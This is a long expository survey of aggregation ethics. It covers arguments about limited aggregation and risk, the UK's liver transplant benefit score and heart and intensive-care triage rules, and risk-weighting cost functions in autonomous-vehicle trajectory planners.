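*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) also uses risk to argue against limited aggregation. Norcross says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. But most people would rather run that risk than have a headache for a day, and they do so when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. So it seems better for the five million to run the risk than to have the headaches. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

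A limited aggregationist could reject the last step, since it assumes that "better than" cannot form a cycle. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) gives an argument about actions instead. It seems permissible to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache. But the risks add up, as they do for cars passing cyclists, so anyone who does this often enough will probably kill somebody while curing a great many headaches, a trade that limited aggregation forbids.

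Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, makes the death certain. Wu (2021) simplifies the case in *Aggregation and Reductio*. In this version, a person walks down a corridor past ten million people with headaches and ten million other people (Wu's number is "a zillion"). At each step, the person can press a button that cures one headache and gives one of the other people a ticket in a lottery with ten million tickets. At the end of the corridor, someone draws a ticket, and whoever holds it dies.

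Suppose there are ten million buttons, each of which cures one headache but carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Pressing any one of them seems permissible, and perhaps even required. But pressing them all cures ten million headaches and is certain to kill one person. If a single button did both, a limited aggregationist would say that one must not press it.

Wu finds three assumptions behind the argument. Each press is permissible if it would be permissible on its own. If every press is permissible, so is the whole series. And if the series is permissible, so is choosing its result all at once. Wu argues that limited aggregationists have to reject this combination anyway, because it causes trouble for them even without risk. A version of Wu's example with the strengths used above takes three days:

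| Day | ARC saves | ARC does not save |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 people from paralysis | 2 people from death |
| Tuesday | 52 people from a broken finger | 12 people from paralysis |
| Wednesday | 1 person from death | 104 people from a broken finger |

By Wednesday evening, a rescuer following ARC has prevented one death, six paralyses and 52 broken fingers, but could have prevented twice as many of each. If the rescuer had faced a single choice between these two groups, any plausible rule would have favored saving the larger one.

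Wu defends limited aggregation by arguing that the three assumptions mix two ways of making a series of choices. On the *immediate perspective*, a rescuer should consider only the people whom today's choice affects. On the *planning perspective*, she should choose the best series as a whole. Each perspective is coherent, but they can lead to different choices, and Wu thinks the same conflict arises with other familiar attitudes. Someone who can't rank coffee and tea may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. Each choice seems reasonable, but she ends up with the same drinks and two dollars less than if she had chosen the other option each day.

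Horton objects to both perspectives. On the immediate perspective, the rescuer should make the three choices in the table but would have to save the larger group if someone offered her the whole choice on Monday. It seems odd that she should work towards a result she would not be allowed to choose directly. On the planning perspective, what she should do on Monday may depend on whether she will live until Wednesday. Wu replies that each objection relies on the other perspective, so a limited aggregationist should pick one and accept its consequences.

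This reply shows that limited aggregation is consistent, but either perspective creates problems for anyone who programs a machine. Software that judges each case separately follows the immediate perspective, and over ten million uses it may make the trade that its designers wanted to forbid. Planning for the whole series would prevent this, but if the series is long enough, even driving to fetch aspirin becomes impermissible. Designers would also have to decide again which acts to count together, as with a limit on risks to bystanders.

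A different answer is to discount each claim by the probability of the harm, as Frick does with complaints about risk and a summary of Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* does with claims. A one-in-ten-million risk of death then has a strength of 0.00001, far below a headache's 1, so one may press every button in the corridor. One may also press the single button that kills a random person, since nobody's risk is any greater. On this view, the ban on trading a death for headaches applies only when somebody's risk is fairly high. Lazar writes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that many people think saving a life matters more than any number of headaches, but that this may not hold for a low enough risk of death.

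In the vehicle example, the passenger has a claim of 30 to option A over option B, the cyclist has a claim of 5 to A, and the pedestrian has a claim of 25 to B. The cyclist's claim doesn't count because it is less than 25% of the pedestrian's, so A wins by 30 to 25. If the pedestrian's claim has extra weight because his prospects are worse, B wins once that weight is above 1.2. If the cyclist's claim counted, the weight would have to be above 1.4.

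Discounting claims can also lead a system to ignore large numbers of deaths. Suppose it can either save one person from certain paralysis or protect a million people who each face a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Each of the million has a claim of 0.1, far too weak to count against the paralysis at 40. The system would therefore prevent the paralysis, and about a thousand people would die. Tomlin notes that Michael Otsuka accepts verdicts of this kind, in which many people's low risks of death do not add up against a certain and serious harm to one person.

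## Allocating organs and intensive care by predicted benefit

Limited aggregation makes little difference to a transplant list, because most people on it stand to lose their lives. Transplant agencies and hospitals still have to decide whether to add up lives, years of life or years in good health, and the choice can change who gets an organ.

### What a system can count

Suppose one donor liver suits two patients, and no other will arrive in time for either. Ruth is 66 and will die in six months without a transplant. Sam is 30 and will die in three years without one. Ruth has a 90% chance of surviving the operation and, if she survives, would live another 12 years. Sam has a 95% chance and would live another 20. Sam also has a disability unrelated to his liver, and a year of his life scores 0.6 of a year in full health on a questionnaire.

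| What the system counts | Ruth | Sam | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant (fewest first) | 0.5 | 3 | Ruth |
| Chance of surviving the operation | 0.90 | 0.95 | Sam |
| Expected survivors after one year | 1.90 | 0.95 | Ruth |
| Expected survivors after four years | 0.90 | 0.95 | Sam |
| Life-years gained within five years | 4.0 | 1.75 | Ruth |
| Life-years gained in total | 10.3 | 16.0 | Sam |
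| Quality-adjusted life-years gained | 10.3 | 9.6 | Ruth |

The two survivor rows give the average number of patients alive, depending on who gets the liver. Sam will be alive in a year with or without it, so treating Ruth leaves an average of 1.9 people alive then. After four years, only the recipient can still be alive. An instruction to save the most lives is therefore incomplete unless it includes a time at which to count survivors.

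The life-years gained are the expected years of life with a transplant minus those without one. For Ruth that is $0.9 \times 12 - 0.5 = 10.3$. If the system counts only the first five years, her gain is $0.9 \times 5 - 0.5 = 4$. Sam's gain reaches Ruth's only when the horizon is 14 years, so a ten-year horizon would still favour Ruth.

A *quality-adjusted life-year* is a year of life multiplied by a rating of its quality, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. This adjustment reduces Sam's gain from 16 to 9.6, so he no longer gets the liver. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues note in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that quality adjustment gives disabled people lower priority. Sam can object that the transplant would give him 16 more years, that he values them as much as anyone would, and that he would have got the liver if he had not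 been disabled.

But a system that ignored quality of life altogether could not distinguish a treatment that ends years of pain from one that doesn't. One compromise is to count only the changes in quality of life that the treatment causes. Sam's disability would then make no difference, since he has it with or without a new liver.

The same adjustment would affect the vehicle's decision. Options A and B were almost tied on expected life-years when the pedestrian was younger than the other two. If he also had Sam's disability, the expected loss would be 21.8 quality-adjusted life-years under A and about 27.6 under B. This would make the case for A, the option more dangerous for him, much stronger.

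Older patients have a different complaint, that a system counting total life-years gives them less weight because their possible gain shrinks with age. Ruth loses the liver to Sam, who could have lived three more years without it. Sam can answer that he would die at 33 without the transplant, while Ruth has already lived twice as long. Someone who gives priority to people with shorter lives would agree with him, regardless of the size of the gain. Defending Ruth requires a principle like the one the German court applied to the hijacked aircraft, that every life has equal protection however little of it is left.

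### The UK's transplant benefit score

Before 2018, the UK offered most donor livers to a local transplant centre first, and the centre usually chose its sickest suitable patient. The country then introduced a national scheme that ranks individual patients by a *transplant benefit score*. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, the agency that runs the scheme defines the score as the area between two survival curves over five years:

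$$B_i = \int_0^5 \big[S_i^{T}(t) - S_i^{N}(t)\big]\,dt$$

Here $S_i^{T}(t)$ is the probability that patient $i$ is alive after $t$ years if she gets this liver, and $S_i^{N}(t)$ is the probability if she gets none. The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average time a patient lives during those years. The score is the difference between the two averages, in days.

This is a utilitarian rule in which welfare is time lived during the next five years. Let $N_j$ be patient $j$'s expected time without a transplant and $T_i$ the recipient's expected time with one. The total for everyone on the list is

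$$\sum_j N_j + (T_i - N_i)$$

The first term is the same whoever gets the liver, so choosing the patient with the highest score maximises the total.

However, the calculation compares a transplant today with no transplant at all, although a patient who doesn't get this liver may get a later one. If Sam could count on another liver within three years, giving this one to Ruth could save them both. So there is good reason to consider urgency even if one cares only about the total benefit.

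According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the score uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, including both people's ages, the patient's blood tests and, for a patient with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. Patients in immediate danger come first, followed by several other groups, including children with a rare liver cancer. The score then ranks adults on the ordinary waiting list whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. It covers only donors whom doctors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient.

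The score covers the main categories of liver disease and cancer, but some patients have other conditions. For each liver that reaches the ordinary list, a computer chooses between the two groups at random, with a 90% chance of choosing the main group. The agency sets the odds by each group's share of new patients, much as the lottery in Taurek's rescue case gives a larger group a better chance. Within the smaller group, the patient who has waited longest comes first.

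Surgeons can decline the computer's offers. In the scheme's first 90 months, NHS Blood and Transplant quickly offered all centres 2,006 livers that centres had declined at every earlier stage. The centres transplanted 777 of them, according to the agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

### Predicted and actual results

Before choosing the score, the agency's statisticians compared it with two other rules. A *need* rule would give the liver to the patient with the shortest expected survival without a transplant, and a *utility* rule to the patient with the longest expected survival after one. This use of "utility" is narrower than the philosophers', because it ignores what would happen without the transplant. The statisticians fitted survival models to patients who had joined the list between 2006 and 2012, then simulated how each rule would have allocated livers from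 629 donors among 1,287 patients who joined in 2013.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme then in use | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit and need rules both roughly halved the number of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant. The benefit rule added 681 patient-years compared with the old scheme, but ranking by need alone would have added about nine-tenths of that. The benefit rule's total was 75 patient-years, or 1.4%, higher than the need rule's. The utility rule prevented no more deaths than the old scheme, since it favours patients who will do well after surgery even if they could safely have waited.

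Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared patients before and after the change. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001) and survival from the time of joining the list improved (p = 0.005). Survival after transplantation did not get worse, although the scheme gave more weight to need.

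Over a longer period the improvement is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults on the ordinary list died or became too ill within a year of joining. For patients who have joined since, the agency's figures range from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The two-year share was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since.

Fewer suitable livers are now available, so these figures don't show that the score has stopped working. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025) records 813 transplants from brain-dead donors in 2017/18 and 561 in 2024/25. Transplants from donors whose hearts had stopped rose from 200 to 313 over the same period, but the score is not used to allocate those livers. The pandemic also disrupted the scheme for several months in 2020.

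The early results also do not show that the improvement came from predicting benefit. The UK introduced the score and national sharing at the same time, so comparing outcomes before and after cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the scheme saved lives by measuring need better, or by reaching very sick patients in regions that previously had too few livers. The simulation supports the first explanation, since the need rule prevented as many deaths as the benefit rule.

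### Younger patients and the five-year horizon

One might expect a score based on survival to favour the young, who have more years to gain. In practice, livers moved from younger patients to older ones after 2018. The predictions for 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh show how this happens:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Median predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
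| Median predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Median benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the UK's older measure of severity, which uses blood tests and ignores age. The score counts at most five years of survival, or 1,826 days, so a 30-year-old who would live for decades with a new liver gets no credit for anything after the fifth year. Both groups come close to the maximum with a transplant, and their predictions differ by only 26 days. Nearly all the difference in score comes from how long they would survive without a transplant.

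Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that warned in 2015, before the scheme began, that the limit underestimated what younger patients would gain and ignored how waiting affects their careers and families. The developers had chosen five years because they lacked data for longer periods. Ruth and Sam's case suggests that extending the horizon slightly might not help much, and predictions for 15 or 20 years would be much less reliable.

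Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients wait on average 156 days longer than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives.

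The agency's defence has some merit. Death rates became more equal across age groups after the scheme began, even as waiting times diverged. If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, a score that ignored age would let more of them die on the list. Younger patients could accept this and still object that they lose more when they die, and that years spent too ill to work or start a family are also a loss. The score leaves out both losses because it only adds up days lived within five years.

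The accuracy of the predictions is also uncertain. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived without the transplant she received. The sickest patients often leave the waiting list by getting a liver, so the records may misrepresent what happens to people who never get one.

The first version of the score had an error of this kind. It predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than similar patients without it, so patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody had noticed how the two models' predictions differed for the same patient. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single model for both groups, which should make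 such errors easier to avoid.

Some patients also told Trivedi that the age effect was unfair because younger people were more often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people's disease more often resulted from drinking. A welfare sum does not include how someone became ill. One could add a penalty for drinking, but as Narayanan and colleagues say, no committee would want to set its size.

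### What had changed by 2026

The agency updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the problem with cancer. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. A broader review followed in 2025, and that March the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to comment on whether the scheme should continue in its current form. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), several charities asked for a review of how the score uses age and for quality of life to count. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.

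PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft review in September, describes its main recommendations. The new score should measure need, including quality of life, and should not use age without adjustment. Patients should be able to appeal against their priority. A right to appeal would address a complaint that Narayanan and colleagues take from the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who found that her doctors could not override the score and that she had no way to appeal.

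The charities want quality of life to count because a transplant can improve it, a different effect from the one that disadvantages Sam. Suppose a patient would expect to live four of the next five years without a transplant, at a quality of 0.5, and 4.5 years with one, at 0.9. She gains only half a year of life but $4.5 \times 0.9 - 4 \times 0.5 = 2.05$ quality-adjusted years, about four times as much. Quality adjustment raises a patient's priority if the transplant would cure what makes her life worse, and lowers it if the transplant would not. The review and PSC Support agree that hospitals lack a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

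The 2013 simulation suggests that moving from benefit to need would lose only 75 patient-years and cause no extra deaths. But this change alone would not help younger patients, because the need model also used age, and the difference between the age groups in Edinburgh came almost entirely from predicted survival without a transplant. The effect on younger patients therefore depends largely on how the new score adjusts for age.

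None of this had replaced the benefit score by mid-2026. In November 2025, the statisticians were still examining what effects the recommendations would have (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, 2025). The following month, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and implementation would begin. In July 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) still described the benefit score as part of the current scheme.

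### Ranking heart patients by urgency

Most countries rank transplant patients by urgency rather than by predicted benefit. Since 2006, the European countries that share organs through Eurotransplant have used a score called MELD, which uses three blood tests to predict who is most likely to die waiting for a liver. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that MELD does not account for deaths after the transplant.

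Ranking by urgency resembles leximin, because the organ goes to the person with the worst prospects, but it can fail the Pareto test. Suppose one patient has a 5% chance of survival with or without a transplant, while another has a 20% chance without it and 90% with it. Under an urgency ranking the first patient gets the organ, though the second would benefit from it and nobody would be worse off if she received it. Under leximin the second patient gets it, since the first patient's chance is the same either way. Agencies can avoid such cases by setting a minimum chance of survival. In its example of the need rule, NHS Blood and Transplant offered the liver only to patients with more than a 50% projected chance of surviving five years.

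In October 2026, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a new urgency score for US heart transplant candidates. HealthDay (2026) reports that Grace Lyden and colleagues developed it from the records of adults waiting for a heart between January 2019 and August 2025. They fitted the score to 21,859 patients, adjusted it on 7,897 and tested it on 8,256. It is based on five laboratory measurements and the use of four heart-support devices. The current system instead sorts patients into six levels of urgency.

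Lyden and colleagues tested how well each system identified the patients who would die soonest among those waiting on the same day. The new score reached 0.807 and the current levels 0.693, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They then reordered the lists of candidates for 45,530 donor hearts by the new score. Of the patients who had received a heart, 67% moved down. The share of first-ranked candidates who died within six weeks, if they had not yet had a transplant, rose from 11.2% to 15.7%.

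That increase means the score is better at putting patients in immediate danger first. For every 1,000 hearts, about 45 more of the first-ranked candidates would be people who would otherwise die within six weeks. William Parker, a co-author, said the result strongly suggests that the new policy could save more lives.

But the score does not predict how long anyone will live with a new heart, or how healthy they will be. Two candidates with the same risk of dying in the next six weeks rank equally, even if a transplant would give one of them two years and the other twenty. The change in ranking also does not show how many people would survive overall. According to *Benefit in liver transplantation*, the sickest liver patients often do worse after surgery. If the new order raised deaths soon after heart surgery by 4.5 percentage points, the increase would cancel the gain from reaching more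 urgent candidates.

### Triage in intensive care

When intensive care beds are short, doctors have less time for prediction, and triage rules usually cover a shorter period. New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic aimed to save the most lives. Doctors were to consider whether a patient would survive the present illness, but not how many years she might live afterwards. An 80-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same chance of recovery therefore had the same priority, whereas counting life-years would favour the younger one. Under the criterion of Echenique and colleagues, by contrast, the priority given to the worst off can vary with how everyone in the hospital is doing.

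Germany put a similar idea into law in December 2022, a year after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament must protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany*, the law applied when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to examine the patients independently and agree on whom to treat.

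These restrictions rule out the calculation that kept Sam from getting a liver, since neither long-term survival nor quality of life counts. Older or disabled patients may still do worse than others, because an illness that makes someone less likely to survive the next few weeks counts against her, even if it is more common among older people.

Ranking patients by their probability of survival with treatment also doesn't always save the most lives. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival with intensive care and 80% without it, while another has a 60% chance with it and none without it. Treating only the first gives 0.9 expected survivors, and treating only the second gives 1.4. The utility rule for livers has this weakness. It matters less in intensive care if doctors first exclude everyone who could manage without an intensive care bed, because for the remaining patients the chance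 of survival with treatment almost equals the benefit.

The German law also forbade doctors to take a bed from one patient to give it to another. If the patient in the last bed has a 10% chance of survival and a new arrival would have an 80% chance in it, the ban reduces the expected number of survivors by up to 0.7. As a side constraint, the ban protects patients from losing treatment they already have, which favors whoever falls ill first. New York's guidelines allowed doctors to withdraw a ventilator from a patient who was not improving.

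Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine challenged the German law, and the Constitutional Court declared it void on 23 September 2025. The court held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage in this way. It therefore did not decide whether short-term survival is an acceptable criterion. Two of the eight judges dissented.

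The duty to protect disabled patients remains, and the German states may pass their own triage rules that respect it. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that until the states do so, doctors must use their own professional judgement. They are no longer liable merely for departing from the federal criterion, but following it will not protect them if their care falls below professional standards.

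## Weighing risks in vehicle motion planning

Unlike a transplant score, which ranks people who need the same organ, a car's motion planner ranks paths, each of which changes the risk to everyone nearby. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that compares those risks explicitly. Later researchers have reused its formulas or tried to correct them.

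The planner first generates candidate trajectories, which are possible paths with a speed at each point. It estimates the risk each one poses to every detected road user, and sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. It then takes the highest level that contains any candidates, calculates a cost function for each of them, and follows the one with the lowest value. It repeats this process after each time step.

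### From predictions to a risk for each road user

A neural network predicts the future position of each of the other road users as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position. The planner uses these distributions to calculate the probability $p$ of a collision with each road user at each moment. This calculation leaves out other sources of error, such as a sensor that measures a cyclist's position wrongly.

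The planner also estimates how much harm $H$ a collision would do to each party. When road users A and B collide, the estimate for A depends mainly on how abruptly A's velocity changes:

$$\Delta v_A = |\vec v_A-\vec v_B|\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}, \qquad H = \bigl[1+\exp(c_0-c_{\text{area}}-c_1\Delta v_A)\bigr]^{-1}$$

Here $m$ is mass, and $|\vec v_A-\vec v_B|$ is the two road users' relative speed. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) lists constants for a similar planner. With those constants, if a 1,500 kg car and a 15,000 kg truck collide head-on, each at 15 metres per second, the harm is about 0.59 for the people in the car and 0.02 for those in the truck.

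$H$ is the probability of at least a serious injury, so a crash certain to kill someone and a crash certain to seriously injure them both score 1. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this measure because they did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong injury. A planner that minimises the sum of these risks minimises the expected number of people seriously injured or killed, which can lead to different choices from minimising expected deaths.

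The risk to a road user is the highest value that $p \times H$ reaches at any moment. Adding the values from every moment would count the same possible collision many times. But taking the maximum means that driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds counts no more than doing so for one second, if the peak is the same.

### The cost function

Let $R_i$ be the risk to road user $i$ and $n$ the number of road users. The risk cost of a trajectory has four parts:

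$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - w_BJ_R$$

(The formula as posted has $J_B$ again in the last place, which would cancel the first term, but the text makes clear that $J_R$ belongs there.)

The first term, $J_B$, is the average risk, $(R_1+\dots+R_n)/n$. For a fixed group of people, it ranks trajectories in the same order as the sum of risks, so it is the utilitarian part of the formula.

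The equality term, $J_E$, is the difference in risk between two road users, averaged over all pairs. It is zero when everyone faces the same risk.

The worst-case term, $J_M$, is the greatest harm that any road user could suffer, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the maximin principle and trace it to Rawls. $J_M$ does not depend on how likely the harm is, whereas Leben's algorithm compares chances of survival.

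The last term gives less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger. Each road user has a responsibility $r_i$, where $0 \le r_i < 1$, and $J_R$ is the sum of $r_iR_i$. A driver who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher $r_i$, as does a vehicle that could have avoided the collision, such as one that runs into another from behind. Motorised road users also get a small amount of responsibility simply because they are heavy.

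Geisslinger and colleagues give the responsibility term $J_R$ the same weight as the average so that endangering a responsible person is never a goal in itself. That works only if both terms are averages, but the posted formula for $J_R$ is a plain sum. With four road users, one of them with a responsibility of 0.5, each unit of risk to that person adds 0.25 to the average and subtracts 0.5 through $J_R$, so increasing that person's risk would lower the combined cost. Dividing $J_R$ by the number of road users removes the problem.

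### The cap on risk and what happens above it

The planner checks each candidate trajectory against a *maximum acceptable risk* before it compares costs. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. For the car itself, the planner combines the risks from different collisions, so two independent risks of 0.1 count as $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

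The cap works like a side constraint with a fallback. As long as some candidate is valid, the planner adds the costs of discomfort and delay to the risk cost, so below the cap it may accept slightly more risk for a smoother or faster ride. If no candidate is valid, it minimises the risk cost alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues left the value of the limit to public debate, noting that speed limits already imply one. In a follow-up, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), the same group tried to derive a limit by comparing self-driving cars with other forms of transport. Lower limits reduced risk in their simulations but, like any limit on single acts, they do not stop small risks from adding up.

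### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They weighted the three risk principles equally, as an example rather than a recommendation.

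Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone relative to the standard planner. The ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it left pedestrians and cyclists with much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

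The accidents that occurred in the simulations only partly supported this. Total harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few accidents to compare. The simulated traffic followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The experiment therefore left out the responsibility term and could not show whether people would take advantage of a car that always gives way. TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* contains the code, so anyone can repeat the test.

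### When equality makes someone worse off for nothing

According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner's principles can directly oppose one another. A case with two road users shows how serious such a conflict can be. If one trajectory gives them risks of (0.1, 0.5) and another gives them (0.5, 0.5), the first dominates the second.

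| Trajectory | Average risk | Difference in risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.4 | $0.3w_B + 0.4w_E$ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | $0.5w_B$ |

The second trajectory has the lower cost whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. The two weights were equal in the published simulations. If each is 1, the costs are 0.7 and 0.5, so the planner favors the second trajectory even though it is better for no one. The worst-case term makes no difference if the trajectories differ only in how likely a collision is. Scaling down all the risks together doesn't change the ranking either, because both terms shrink in proportion. In ordinary driving, comfort and speed could still reverse the choice, but under the fallback only the risk terms count.

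The threshold of one half holds for any number of road users. If $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest risk, $R_{(2)}$ the second lowest and so on, the first two terms of the cost equal

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[w_B + 2w_E\,\frac{2k-n-1}{n-1}\right]R_{(k)}$$

This is a weighted sum in which people in more danger count for more, as in the geometric Gini rule, but the weights rise less steeply. The safest person's weight is proportional to $w_B - 2w_E$. When that is negative, added danger to the safest person counts as an improvement. If $w_B$ and $w_E$ are equal and the crowd is large, this happens for roughly the safest quarter of people.

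For the vehicle with options A, B and C, equal weights give costs of about 0.62, 0.45 and 0.72, so the planner chooses B. The worst-case term is the same for all three because every option could kill someone. If A also gave the cyclist a 0.05 risk of death, its cost would fall to 0.60, even though the added risk helps nobody.

If the equality weight $w_E$ stays below half of $w_B$, these two terms will never favour a dominated option. B beats A once $w_E$ is above one-sixth of $w_B$, so a designer who wants to protect the pedestrian can choose a weight between one-sixth and one-half of $w_B$. An egalitarian can accept this limit, since (0.5, 0.5) can be better in one respect without being better overall. Deleting dominated candidates first would also work, but only when the dominance is exact.

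The worst-case term can also violate the Pareto test. Suppose two road users each have a one-in-a-million chance of a crash with a harm of 0.9 on one trajectory, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash with a harm of 0.5 on another. The second trajectory gives both of them more than 500 times as much risk. But with equal weights and $\gamma = 1$, the planner ranks it as better, because its total cost is about 0.50 and the first trajectory's is about 0.90. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the worst-case term, but $\gamma$ has to be very large before the ranking reverses.

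### Learning the same principles by trial and error

Li and Okhrin used the average, equality and worst-case terms to train a driving system by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties in simulation. They gave each term a weight of 3.33, so the equality weight is again too high to guarantee Pareto efficiency.

The system earns reward for making progress and reaching its destination, and loses reward for collisions and leaving the road. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected ethical cost below a fixed limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so training replays them more often. Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, whose cost included only the risk to the car, and a standard version with no such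 cost.

| Version | Cost limit | Average risk to the car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In one test, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to squeeze past the cyclist, while the ethical version stayed behind.

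At the two stricter limits, the ethical version was also safer for the car itself. Li and Okhrin infer that protecting others benefits the passenger too. That may be partly true, but the training method may also explain the result. Once the selfish version meets its limit, training no longer pushes it to reduce the car's risk, only to earn more reward. The same numerical limit may also be stricter for the ethical version, whose cost includes the worst possible harm, and a stricter limit would make any version drive more carefully. The scores of both versions varied widely, so the gap between them is much less certain than the gap between either one and the standard version.

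A learned driver is also harder to correct. One could delete the dominated candidates from the list in Geisslinger's planner. The neural network in Li and Okhrin's system outputs a target speed and position directly, so there is no list of alternatives to check.

### Whose risk to reduce

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating every risk from the car's own point of view. A cyclist who has not noticed the car does not know what it will do next, which adds to the danger. The paper's planner therefore estimates both the risk that each other road user poses to the car and the risk that the car poses to that road user. An *egoistic* planner minimises the first risk, an *altruistic* planner minimises the second, and a *collective* planner minimises the average of the two.

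The experiment used 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or motorway traffic. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. These changes varied with how uncertain the other road users were about the car's movements. At one junction, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass.

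Here, unlike in Li and Okhrin's tests, protecting others increases the passenger's risk, as one would expect when the planner's egoistic mode directly minimises risk to the car. Neither the egoistic nor the collective planner is Pareto-better than the other, because each is better for somebody. The case for the collective planner depends on adding up risks, and its total was lower than the egoistic planner's or about the same. The altruistic planner had the highest total. It put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

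The collective car also drove more assertively when others could easily predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when others' uncertainty about its movements was low, and slowed to take a later, wider gap when that uncertainty was higher. The experimenters set these uncertainty levels by hand because models of what other drivers expect from a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The planner also leaves out collisions between other road users, so it would not penalise a manoeuvre for making two of them hit each other.

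### Ranking rules instead of adding costs

In all these planners, enough of one good can make up for a lack of another. A *rulebook* avoids this by ranking the rules. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on one rule, it does better on a more important rule. Some rules, such as comfort and keeping traffic moving, may have no ranking relative to each other.

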